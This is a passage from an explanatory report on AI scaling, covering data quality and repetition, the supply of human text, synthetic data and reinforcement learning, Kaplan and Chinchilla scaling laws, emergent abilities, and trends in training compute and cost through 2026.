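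MMLU is a multiple-choice benchmark on which guessing scores 25%. Selecting better pages helped more than doubling the amount of text and training. When the group removed the overlaps it could detect between the test questions and the selected pages, the MMLU score rose slightly, so leaked questions do not explain the improvement.

Li's group also reports that its model nearly matched Meta's Llama 3 8B on MMLU, scoring 64% against 66%, with 6.6 times less compute. This is weaker evidence about the effect of data, because the two models also differed in other ways. The group lacked the resources to test models above 7 billion parameters or to measure fully how much results vary by chance from run to run.

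### Repeating the same text

A developer who discards 90% of the text from the web may have to train on the rest more than once. Image networks had always made many passes through their training data, but most early large language models made only one. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models to measure the effect of repeating data. In one comparison, two networks with 8.7 billion parameters each were trained on 178 billion tokens. One saw new text throughout, while the other made four passes over 44 billion tokens and finished with a loss only 0.5% higher.

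From such runs the group fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that repeated text is worth:

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R\* is a constant that the group estimated at about 15. For four passes, R is 3 and D′ is 3.7 U, so training on the same text four times is worth almost as much as training once on four times as much text. Sixteen passes are worth about 10.5 times the original text, and further passes can never raise this above 16 times the original text.

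The formula overestimates the value of heavy repetition. It implies that another pass can never do harm, but in the group's own runs with 44 passes, the networks overfitted and the loss began to rise partway through. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, saw the same with a network of 300 million parameters trained on 200 million tokens, and they tested two remedies. The first was much stronger weight decay, a rule that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. The best setting for their largest networks was more than 30 times the usual one. The second was to average the predictions of several networks trained separately. By their estimate, the standard method would need about five times as much text to match the two remedies together. The exact factor is unreliable because the estimate is for infinitely many infinitely large networks, extrapolated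 from networks of at most 1.4 billion parameters. Still, the result suggests that the amount of data a network needs depends partly on the training method.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition by looking up, for each repeated run, how much fresh text would have given the same loss. A token in the second pass was worth 87% to 102% of a fresh one. After that the value fell faster than Muennighoff's formula predicts. The average repeated token lost half its value after four or five passes in runs with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten in runs with 300. The formula predicts about 25. The models in these measurements were much smaller, with 23 to 361 million parameters, which may account for some of the gap. But about a quarter of the repeated runs that they could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass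 over the same text, which is impossible under the formula.

Larger models also tolerated less repetition. When the training data was fixed at one billion tokens, the best number of passes through it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. This matters to developers whose models keep growing while their supply of text hardly grows.

### The stock of human text

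In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated for the research institute Epoch AI when language models would use up the public text that people have written. Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, with about 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At about 4 bytes per token, that is roughly 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, the group estimated a median of 510 trillion and a range of 130 to 2,100 trillion. They assumed that between 10% and 40% of this was good enough to use and that repeating it in training could make it worth up to five times as much text, which gave an effective stock of around 300 trillion tokens.

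The largest training sets in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach 300 trillion tokens in just under four years. The median forecast for reaching that size was therefore 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032.

Demand is growing so fast that errors in the estimated stock of text make little difference. If the web held twice as much usable text, the supply would run out less than ten months later. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that private posts and messages would add about a year and a half, and noted that using them would gravely violate people's privacy. Paying for new text would not help much either. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

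The group has already moved the date once. It first predicted in 2022 that high-quality text would run out in 2026, but developers then learned to make better use of the data they had (Fortune, 2024). Elon Musk has since declared human training data exhausted, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has spoken of "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* disputes this, though OpenMined develops tools for using private data and so has a stake in the answer. Outsiders cannot settle the question because the leading companies do not publish the size of their training sets.

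Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the compute used for this stage of training grows fourfold a year, while the amount of text on the web grows by only 3%. Text is scarcer in languages other than English. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content and that the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028.

### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

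A language model can also write training text, called synthetic data, for other models. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) compared synthetic data with web text by training more than 1,000 models, the largest with 3 billion parameters. For one kind of synthetic data, a model rewrote web pages in clearer English or as questions and answers. For the other, it wrote new textbook chapters on topics taken from the web.

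Neither rewritten web pages nor synthetic textbooks beat ordinary web text on their own, and the textbooks did notably worse. Mixtures did better. Models trained on one third rewritten pages and two thirds ordinary ones reached the same loss 5 to 10 times sooner when the training set was large. However, Kang's group used unfiltered web pages for comparison, and rewriting a messy page as clear prose partly serves the same purpose as filtering, so the advantage over well-filtered text could be much smaller. Synthetic text also helped less as models grew.

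Some researchers fear "model collapse", in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose the rarer and stranger parts of human writing. Kang's group found no sign of it with rewritten pages but some with textbooks. However, they tested only one generation of models, and the feared loss builds up over many. Caswell (2026), in *The internet is full of AI slop*, reports newer research suggesting that even tiny amounts of human data may prevent collapse.

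Reinforcement learning is another way around the shortage of text. The model attempts a mathematics problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. One problem can yield thousands of attempts, so developers can use computing power to produce training examples, as they did for AlphaGo Zero. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a model called R1-Zero this way without showing it any worked solutions. Its score on AIME, a mathematics contest for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 71%. Reinforcement learning supplemented the 14.8 trillion tokens of text from which the model had first learned.

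Training on self-generated data also requires answers that a program can check. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues already considered such data promising for mathematics, programming and games, but doubted that it would work as well where checking is hard, as with most writing. Where it does work, their forecast of when human text runs out is little help in predicting when progress will slow, and they did not claim otherwise.

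### More data needs a larger model and more compute

Many of these experiments changed the computing power along with the data, since a larger dataset takes longer to process. Muennighoff's group, however, trained two large networks with the same amount of computation, and giving one of them four times as much unique text improved its loss by only about 0.5%. The group also held the text at 100 million tokens while increasing the number of passes and parameters. This cut the loss by over half, but the best result took around 7,000 times as much compute.

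These comparisons do not show that compute matters more than data, because the first pair already had 44 billion tokens to learn from and the second comparison started from a tiny model of about 7 million parameters. The benefit of more data depends on the network trained on it. When Sun's group replaced ImageNet with 300 million images, a 152-layer network gained 3 points in object detection and a 50-layer one gained 1.87. An earlier experiment with 100 million Flickr photographs had found that detection stopped improving, which Sun's group attributed mainly to that experiment's smaller networks.

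More compute also eventually stops helping when the amount of data is fixed. For half a billion tokens of text, Chai and Xiong predict the lowest loss from a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 passes over the data. Within the range they tested, using more compute than that makes the model worse, whether for extra passes or extra parameters.

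## Experiments on model size and computing power

To measure what size and computing power contribute, researchers train one kind of network many times at different scales and look for a formula that fits the results. Suppose a network trained on 10 million tokens reaches a loss of 5.0, and one trained on 100 million tokens reaches 4.0, which is 20% lower. If the next tenfold increase lowers the loss by 20% again, to 3.2, the results follow a power law:

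L = a × D^(−b)

L is the loss, D is the number of tokens, a is a constant that depends on the task, and b is the exponent, which sets how fast the loss falls. Here b is about 0.097, because 10^(−0.097) is 0.8. On a chart with two logarithmic axes, the results lie on a straight line whose steepness is b. Researchers can extend the line to predict the loss of a network that nobody has trained yet. Because any two points lie on a line, a convincing fit needs many runs over a wide range.

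### Straight lines in four fields

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) at the Chinese company Baidu plotted error against training set size on logarithmic axes and found straight lines in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They drew samples from each training set, each about twice as large as the last. On each sample they trained networks of different sizes to find the one with the lowest error on new examples. The work took about 50 years of GPU time.

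| Field | What they measured | Exponent | Extra data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | wrong first guesses | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | wrong characters | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Translation | wrong tokens | 0.128 | 225 times |
| Word-by-word language models | loss | 0.066 | 39,000 times |

The last column is calculated from the exponents and assumes that the lines continue that far. Statistical theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, which would mean that halving the error takes four times or twice the data, respectively. Nobody could explain why the measured exponents were so much smaller.

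The lines flatten at both ends. With fewer than about 25 pictures per category, the ImageNet networks did no better than guessing. Some error must also remain however much data is added, for instance because some labels are wrong, but Hestness's group reached that limit only on toy problems.

Better designs moved the lines down without making them steeper. Two quite different kinds of word model had almost the same exponent. For models that predict text character by character, a better rule for adjusting the weights lowered the loss by about 5% at every size. With an exponent of about 0.095, getting the same reduction from data alone would take 1.7 times as much data. The researchers held the method fixed to get each straight line, so the lines do not show that methods are unimportant.

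### Kaplan's laws for language models

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did the same for transformers, mostly at OpenAI. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the table that turns tokens into numbers, and their training sets had between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a power law in each of three quantities, as long as the other two were not holding it back:

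| Quantity | Exponent | Fall in loss when it grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 20% |
| Compute | 0.050 | 11% |

The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The type of network did matter, since LSTMs, an older type that reads text one word at a time, predicted the first tokens of a passage as well as transformers did but fell behind on later ones. Because the compute exponent is so small, any change of method that lowers the loss by 5% has the same effect as using 2.8 times as much compute.

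Kaplan's group also supplied the usual rule for estimating training compute. To process one token, a network multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Sending the error back through the network takes about twice as much work, or four more. With N parameters and D tokens, the total is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

A fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any increase in compute should go into making the model larger, and wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." For ten times the compute, they recommended a model about 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as much text. They also advised stopping training while the loss was still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach.

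They knew their laws had to fail somewhere. If text grew that slowly, the compute line would eventually predict a lower loss than the data line allowed. The two lines crossed at around a trillion parameters, though they warned that this figure could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. They also had no solid theory of why any of the laws held. Five years later, *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still described the reason as unclear.

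### GPT-3 as a test

A trend may not continue beyond the range in which it was measured, and later in 2020 OpenAI tested this one with much larger models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes eight models of essentially the same design, with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. The largest, GPT-3, had ten times as many parameters as any comparable earlier model. According to the paper, the range of sizes allowed OpenAI to test the power law on both the loss and language tasks.

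The loss stayed close to the predicted line for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with at most a slight departure. Some researchers had expected the gains to stop. On LAMBADA, a benchmark in which a program has to guess the last word of a passage, a recent doubling of model size had gained only 1.5%, and critics had concluded that more hardware and data were "not the path forward". GPT-3 scored 76%, against a previous best of 68%.

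Before GPT-3, developers usually trained a language model further on thousands of examples of each new task. Brown's group instead put a few worked examples into the text the model had to continue, without changing its weights. On LAMBADA, such examples lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20 points but raised GPT-3's by ten, to 86%. The ability to learn a task from examples in the text thus depended on the model's size. GPT-3 still did poorly at judging whether one sentence follows from another and on some tests of reading comprehension. A programming error had also left some test material in its training text, although the group estimated that this seldom made much difference.

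All eight models were trained on 300 billion tokens, so compute grew with the number of parameters and the experiment cannot separate their effects. It also could not show whether GPT-3 was the best use of its compute budget, because OpenAI had followed Kaplan's advice to use additional compute for larger models and did not train a smaller one on more text for comparison.

### Chinchilla

For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes with each. The loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because a model that is too large for its budget is trained on too little text, and one that is too small cannot make full use of its text. As the budget grew, the best number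 of parameters and the best number of training tokens grew at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, a model should therefore be about 3.2 times as large and be trained on about 3.2 times as much text.

Hoffmann's group traced the disagreement with Kaplan partly to the step size in gradient descent. Developers start with large steps and shrink them towards the end of training, which lowers the loss considerably. Kaplan's group planned every run for the same length and treated readings from partway through as results of shorter runs. The steps were still large at those points, so short training looked worse than it was, which distorted the estimate of how model size and the amount of training text should grow with compute. Most of Kaplan's models were also very small, and Hoffmann's group found that the relation between compute and the best model size bends slightly as models grow.

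The best ratio at the scale of the time was about 20 training tokens (D) per parameter (N). Substituting D = 20N into the compute rule C = 6ND gives C = 120N², so the best model size is the square root of C/120. DeepMind had just spent 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP on Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. By this rule, the best size for that budget was 69 billion parameters, so DeepMind trained Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens.

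Chinchilla scored 67.6% on the exam questions of MMLU, against 60.0% for Gopher, and did better on 51 of the 57 subjects. On BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks, it scored 65.1% against 54.4%. Some of the gain may have come from other changes, since Chinchilla also had a better rule for adjusting weights and a slightly different mixture of text, and the group's smaller tests show that the new training set-up helped. Still, Chinchilla did better than Gopher at a quarter of the size and with about the same compute, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that size matters most.

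### The formula and its correction

Hoffmann's group also fitted one formula to all its runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss the formula predicts.
- E is the loss that would remain for a perfect model, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The group's estimate was 1.69.
- N is the number of parameters. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a model of limited size, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34.
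- D is the number of training tokens. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on limited text, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

For the two DeepMind models, it gives these results:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute (6 × N × D) | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Unavoidable loss (E) | 1.69 | 1.69 |
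| Loss from limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Loss from limited text | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Shrinking the model raises the loss by 0.03, and the additional text lowers it by 0.09. Almost all of Gopher's avoidable loss came from a shortage of text. The overall difference is small, equivalent to a rise from 13.6% to 14.4% in the typical probability the model assigns to the right next token.

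Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the constants in this formula are wrong. DeepMind had not released its data, but its paper included a chart that showed each training run as a dot, coloured by loss. The Epoch AI team extracted the dots' positions and colours from the file and refitted the formula to 240 runs. The published constants fitted these points badly. They also implied that Chinchilla should have had about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind's other two methods gave 20. DeepMind also stated, to within a thousandth, the rate at which model size should grow with compute. That precision would have required some 600,000 training runs.

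Hoffmann's co-authors confirmed the cause. Their fitting program averaged the errors over all runs when it should have added them up, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before it had found the best fit. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in print made matters worse. The corrected formula is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2,085.43/D^0.3658

The refitted formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla still comes out ahead, but by less than half as much as under the original formula. The refit still supports increasing parameters and training text together, at a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. The individual constants are less reliable. The standard error of B, for example, is 1,293, more than half of the estimate.

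*Skaling* (2026) combines features of Kaplan's and Hoffmann's versions of the formula. In one comparison, the combined formula reduced the error in predictions for larger models from 1.48 to 0.47 on the paper's scale. For the most distant predictions, the improvement ranged from slight to sixfold, depending on which runs were used to fit it.

Developers now often depart from the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter on purpose. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute but ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards. By the corrected formula, a model half the size of Chinchilla could reach the same loss with about 3.6 trillion tokens. Training it would take 30% more compute, but each answer would take half as much, so a company with many users would soon use less compute overall. By the same formula,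 however, a model with 8 billion parameters could never match Chinchilla's loss, however much text it was trained on.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

A predicted difference of a few hundredths in loss corresponded to a 7.6-point difference on MMLU, which no one could have predicted from the formula. Kaplan's group had already warned that a smooth fall in loss might hide abrupt changes in what models can do.

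Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of apparent cases. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when the score jumped. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Brown's group suspected that the model's design was the reason and suggested trying another, but Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and much the same design, later beat chance.

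In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the jumps in ability come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a model adds numbers whose sum has five digits, and gets each digit right independently with the same probability. As that probability rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the chance of getting all five right rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. If a test gives no credit for partly correct answers, scores stay near zero and then climb steeply, even though the underlying skill improves steadily. "The transition is much more predictable than people give it credit for," Sanmi Koyejo told Quanta Magazine (2024).

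Wei's group had anticipated part of this. On six tasks, it found that the loss on the correct answers was already falling in small models whose scores were still close to zero. But the group thought scoring could not fully explain the jumps, since they also occur on multiple-choice tests, where a model doesn't have to get several parts of an answer right. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) replaced accuracy on two exam benchmarks with continuous measures, such as the probability that the model gave the right option. Performance still didn't improve until the training loss fell below a certain level.

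Better evidence comes from training the same model repeatedly with different random starting weights. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that the results fall into two clusters, models that have learned a task and models that have not, even under a continuous measure. According to *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), larger models are more likely to learn a task, and the change comes abruptly during training, when the network learns which earlier tokens the task requires it to attend to. That study used models of at most 410 million parameters, with ten random starts for each size.

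These results largely reconcile the two camps. If 20% of small models and 80% of large ones learn a task, the average over many models rises smoothly with size. But a company trains its largest model once, and that model either has the ability or lacks it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all.

The dispute matters less for forecasting than it seems. Someone who needs correct sums cares about whole answers, so a smooth curve for single-digit accuracy helps only if one knows how to convert it into accuracy on whole answers. Wei's group could see the loss falling on its six tasks but could not predict the model size at which the scores would rise.

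A scaling law is therefore a good guide to the loss of a larger model built by the same method, within or not too far beyond the range researchers have tested. It contains no term for arithmetic, planning or scientific work, and no level of loss that corresponds to AGI. A model that reached the floor E would predict the kind of text in its training data as well as possible, but the curve does not show whether its abilities would be as broad as a human's.

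### Scaling reinforcement learning

Since 2024, developers have rapidly increased the compute they use for reinforcement learning after training models on text, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. Researchers usually measure the results of this stage by the share of problems solved, which cannot exceed 100%, so a power law fits poorly.

Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a replacement and settled on an S-shaped curve. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that its authors have since updated, gives the formula:

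r = r₀ + (A − r₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here r is the score after compute C, r₀ is the score at the start, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. (A and B are unrelated to the constants in Hoffmann's formula.) Suppose a model starts at 20%, the ceiling is 60%, M is 10,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. After 10,000 hours the score is 40%. Tripling the compute brings it to 50%, tripling it again to 56%, and a third tripling to less than 59%.

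Khatri's group fitted the curve to the early part of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and the prediction remained accurate up to 100,000 GPU-hours. Such predictions help researchers choose between methods, because the one that learns fastest at first may have the lower ceiling. Larger batches and longer answers, for example, slowed learning early on but raised the ceiling. Model size had the largest effect. A bigger model, which uses about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, matched the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

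The ceiling applies to one model trained by one method, so it does not mark the limit of what reinforcement learning can achieve. It does mean that adding compute to an unchanged set-up eventually brings almost no improvement, and that the earlier training on text still matters. One reason is that a model can learn only from attempts that succeed. If it has a 5% chance of solving a problem, 64 attempts will include at least one success 96% of the time. If the chance is one in 10,000, all 64 attempts will almost certainly fail, and the model gets no information about how to improve.

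*CoScale-RL* (2026) describes a way to train a model on problems it cannot yet solve. The program first collects more worked solutions to these problems and trains the model on them. Once the model sometimes succeeds, the program uses more compute for its attempts.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size, batch size and step size for reinforcement learning follow power laws in compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) examines how to divide a compute budget between pretraining and post-training, using chess, where a model can first learn from human games and then improve by playing for a result that a program can check. It also cites a 2025 study in which the gains from post-training levelled off as compute for both stages grew. Researchers have not yet tested any of these laws for as long as they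 have tested Kaplan's and Hoffmann's laws for language models.

### Thinking longer

A developer can also use more compute after training, each time the model answers a question. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and reported that its scores rose with both more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model of Chinchilla's size uses 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to write 10,000 tokens of reasoning. Training Chinchilla took about as much compute as 420 million such answers. Reasoning ten times as long therefore adds little compute for a few hard problems, but a large amount for a service with millions of users.

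Several methods make a model think longer. CoScale-RL mentions one that adds the word "Wait" so that the model carries on reasoning. Another method is to let the model try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten is correct is 89%.

Reasoning at run time can partly substitute for model size, but its benefits also depend partly on size. Charlie Snell and colleagues argued in 2024 that extra computation at run time, used well, can do more than extra parameters. But Wei's group had found in 2022 that asking models to reason step by step helped with mathematical word problems only above roughly 100 billion parameters. Khatri's group later showed that this threshold was not permanent by training an 8-billion-parameter model to reason better. Run-time computation can also be used for repeated attempts at a problem, but a correct answer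 among ten is of little use unless a person or program can identify it.

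## Measured growth in computing power and its share of the progress

Researchers gather statistics on systems that people built for other reasons to estimate how much compute the whole field has used and how much of its progress that compute explains. Scaling experiments cannot show the field's total compute use or its share of the progress.

### Estimating the compute of a training run

Developers seldom report how much compute they used, so someone has to work it out. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez wrote in 2018, describes two methods, and AlexNet is simple enough for both. The first is to count operations. AlexNet takes about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps to process a picture. As in Kaplan's rule, each step counts as two operations, and sending the error back triples the total. For 1.2 million pictures and 90 passes, this gives

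0.75 × 10⁹ × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The second method starts from the hardware. The Toronto team ran two GPUs for about five and a half days, or 475,200 seconds, and each GPU had a top speed of 1.58 × 10¹² operations per second. Chips rarely reach their top speed, so Amodei and Hernandez assumed that these ran at a third of it:

2 × 1.58 × 10¹² × 475,200 × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

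The two results agree well, and the database of Epoch AI gives 4.7 × 10¹⁷.

Estimates for recent models are much rougher, because the leading companies no longer publish the number of parameters or the amount of training data. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which presents Epoch AI's figures, explains how far to trust them. If the developer has published technical details, the estimate should be right to within a factor of 3. If the details come from a leak or an engineer's remark on a podcast, the margin is a factor of 10, and for the most speculative entries it is 31. (These are 90% ranges, so one estimate in ten should fall outside them.)

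Some of the speculative compute figures are estimated from a model's benchmark scores. These figures cannot be used as evidence that compute improves performance, because estimating them this way requires assuming that it does. About half of the 1,102 notable models have no compute figure, and Our World in Data notes that many of these are the newest leading models.

### From AlexNet to GPT-6 Astra

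Amodei and Hernandez found that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in 2017, doubling every 3.4 months. In an addendum, OpenAI looked back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled about every two years before 2012, and that slumps in AI funding had hardly affected this rate.

The 300,000-fold rise depends on what counts as training. Epoch AI's table lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, only about 1,400 times as much as AlexNet. The table probably counts only the adjustment of the network's weights and leaves out the games the program played against itself. Epoch AI says those games took most of the compute for the later AlphaGo systems, and it excludes two of these systems from its trend for leading models because they distort it heavily. The same problem now affects language models, which generate huge numbers of attempts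 during reinforcement learning.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 systems, compared with 15 in OpenAI's original analysis. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 20 months, roughly in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. After 2010, it doubled about every six months. Starting in 2012 instead of 2010 barely changes this rate, so the acceleration does not depend on AlexNet.

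Sevilla's group also found a separate trend among very large models, which companies began to train in late 2015. Compute for these models started about a hundred times above the main trend and doubled every ten months. This helps to explain why earlier estimates disagreed. Amodei and Hernandez measured growth up to AlphaGo Zero, while a later analyst measured it from 2018 to 2020 and found a doubling time of more than two years, since GPT-3 took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero's compute was unusually high, so a trend line is too steep if it ends there and too flat if it starts there. However, Sevilla's group chose the very large models by intuition and had only 16 of them, so the slower growth among them could be noise.

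More recent data support the six-month figure better than OpenAI's 3.4 months. Epoch AI fitted a trend to 428 notable models released since 2010 and found that computing power grew 4.7-fold a year, with a 90% range of 4.3 to 5.2. For leading language models since 2020, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives fivefold growth a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimate of any model, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

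| System | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1 |
| Transformer | June 2017 | 7.4 × 10¹⁸ | 16 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 660,000 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 45 million |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 billion |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 2 billion |

Compute grew two-billion-fold between the first and last rows, which is about 30.9 doublings. The two releases were 167 months apart, so compute doubled every 5.4 months on average. Astra's figure is uncertain, but even a tenfold error would change this little over such a long period. The doubling time would be 6.1 months if the estimate were ten times too high and 4.9 months if it were ten times too low. At the rate before 2010, compute would have grown only about 330-fold in those 14 years.

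OpenAI has confirmed that Astra came from its largest training run so far, which used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Axios). AlexNet used two GPUs, so the number of chips accounts for a factor of at least 50,000, and the remaining factor of about 40,000 must come from faster chips and a longer run. Between AlexNet and Astra, a Google system used 800 GPUs in 2016 and Meta's Llama 3.1 used 16,384 in 2024, according to Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*. OpenAI plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*.

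### How much of the growth came from money

Epoch AI splits the growth in compute since 2018 into three factors. In a typical year, the largest runs used chips 1.41 times as fast as the year before, used 1.69 times as many of them and lasted 1.53 times as long. Because these factors multiply, their contributions can be compared by counting doublings. Faster chips supplied about a quarter of the doublings, more chips two fifths and longer runs a third.

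Training compute can grow because developers spend more or because each dollar buys more computation. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the performance of AI chips per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, while the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. The product of the two, 1.49 × 3.5 = 5.2, is close to the fivefold annual growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending therefore accounts for about three quarters of the growth and cheaper computation for one quarter.

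The cost trend is less certain than the compute trend. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, based on 45 leading models up to 2024, found that training costs grew 2.4-fold a year, which would reduce spending's share of the growth in compute to about 60%. *The price of the frontier*, by the commentator Dror Poleg, uses Epoch AI's data to show that the record cost of a training run has risen from under a million dollars a decade ago to hundreds of millions. Since GPT-4, however, it has risen only about tenfold, or roughly doubled each year. GPT-4 is a high starting point for that comparison, because it used about eight times as much compute as any earlier model in Epoch AI's table.

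By Epoch AI's figures, the computation used in the largest training runs grew about 10,000-fold between 2020 and 2026. If training budgets had stayed flat and each dollar had bought 49% more computation every year, it would have grown only about 11-fold. Amodei and Hernandez had already concluded in 2018 that growth came mainly from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them, and less from better chips.

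These figures cover only the final training run. Companies also pay for experiments, failed runs and the computers that answer users' questions. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Such growth is unlikely to last. Some of it has come from longer training runs, but Epoch AI expects this source to run out around 2027, because a developer who waits too long for a run to finish could do better by starting later with newer chips and methods. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as that of the largest training runs. OpenAI and Anthropic can outpace it for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. After that, Epoch AI points out, total chip production would have to grow faster. But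 companies' investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, which is what the world was spending on computer hardware of every kind in 2018, when Amodei and Hernandez cited that figure as a reason to think absolute limits were far away.

### Dividing the progress

Compute grew enormously while AI improved, but the number of researchers and the range of available methods grew too. Several studies have tried to estimate how much each contributed to the progress. They measure improvements in methods by how much less compute is needed to reach the same result. If a 2016 network needs 100 units of compute to reach a certain score and a 2019 network needs 10, methods improved tenfold in three years.

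Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2022) used published results on ImageNet instead of retraining every old design at every size. They fitted a scaling law with an additional term for the year, so that a given amount of compute counts for more in later years. The fit compares networks that used similar amounts of compute at different dates, and networks from similar dates that used different amounts. They found that the compute needed for the same result had halved about every nine months.

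To turn this into shares, Erdil and Besiroglu had to account for the fact that each cause's credit depends on the order in which the causes are added. The same problem made it hard to judge dropout and AlexNet's large upper layers separately. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each cause's credit over all possible orders. Suppose more compute alone would have raised accuracy by 10 points, better methods alone by 5, and both together by 25. If compute is added first, it gets 10 points and methods get the remaining 15. If methods are added first, they get 5 and compute gets 20. Averaging the two orders gives compute 15 points and methods 10.

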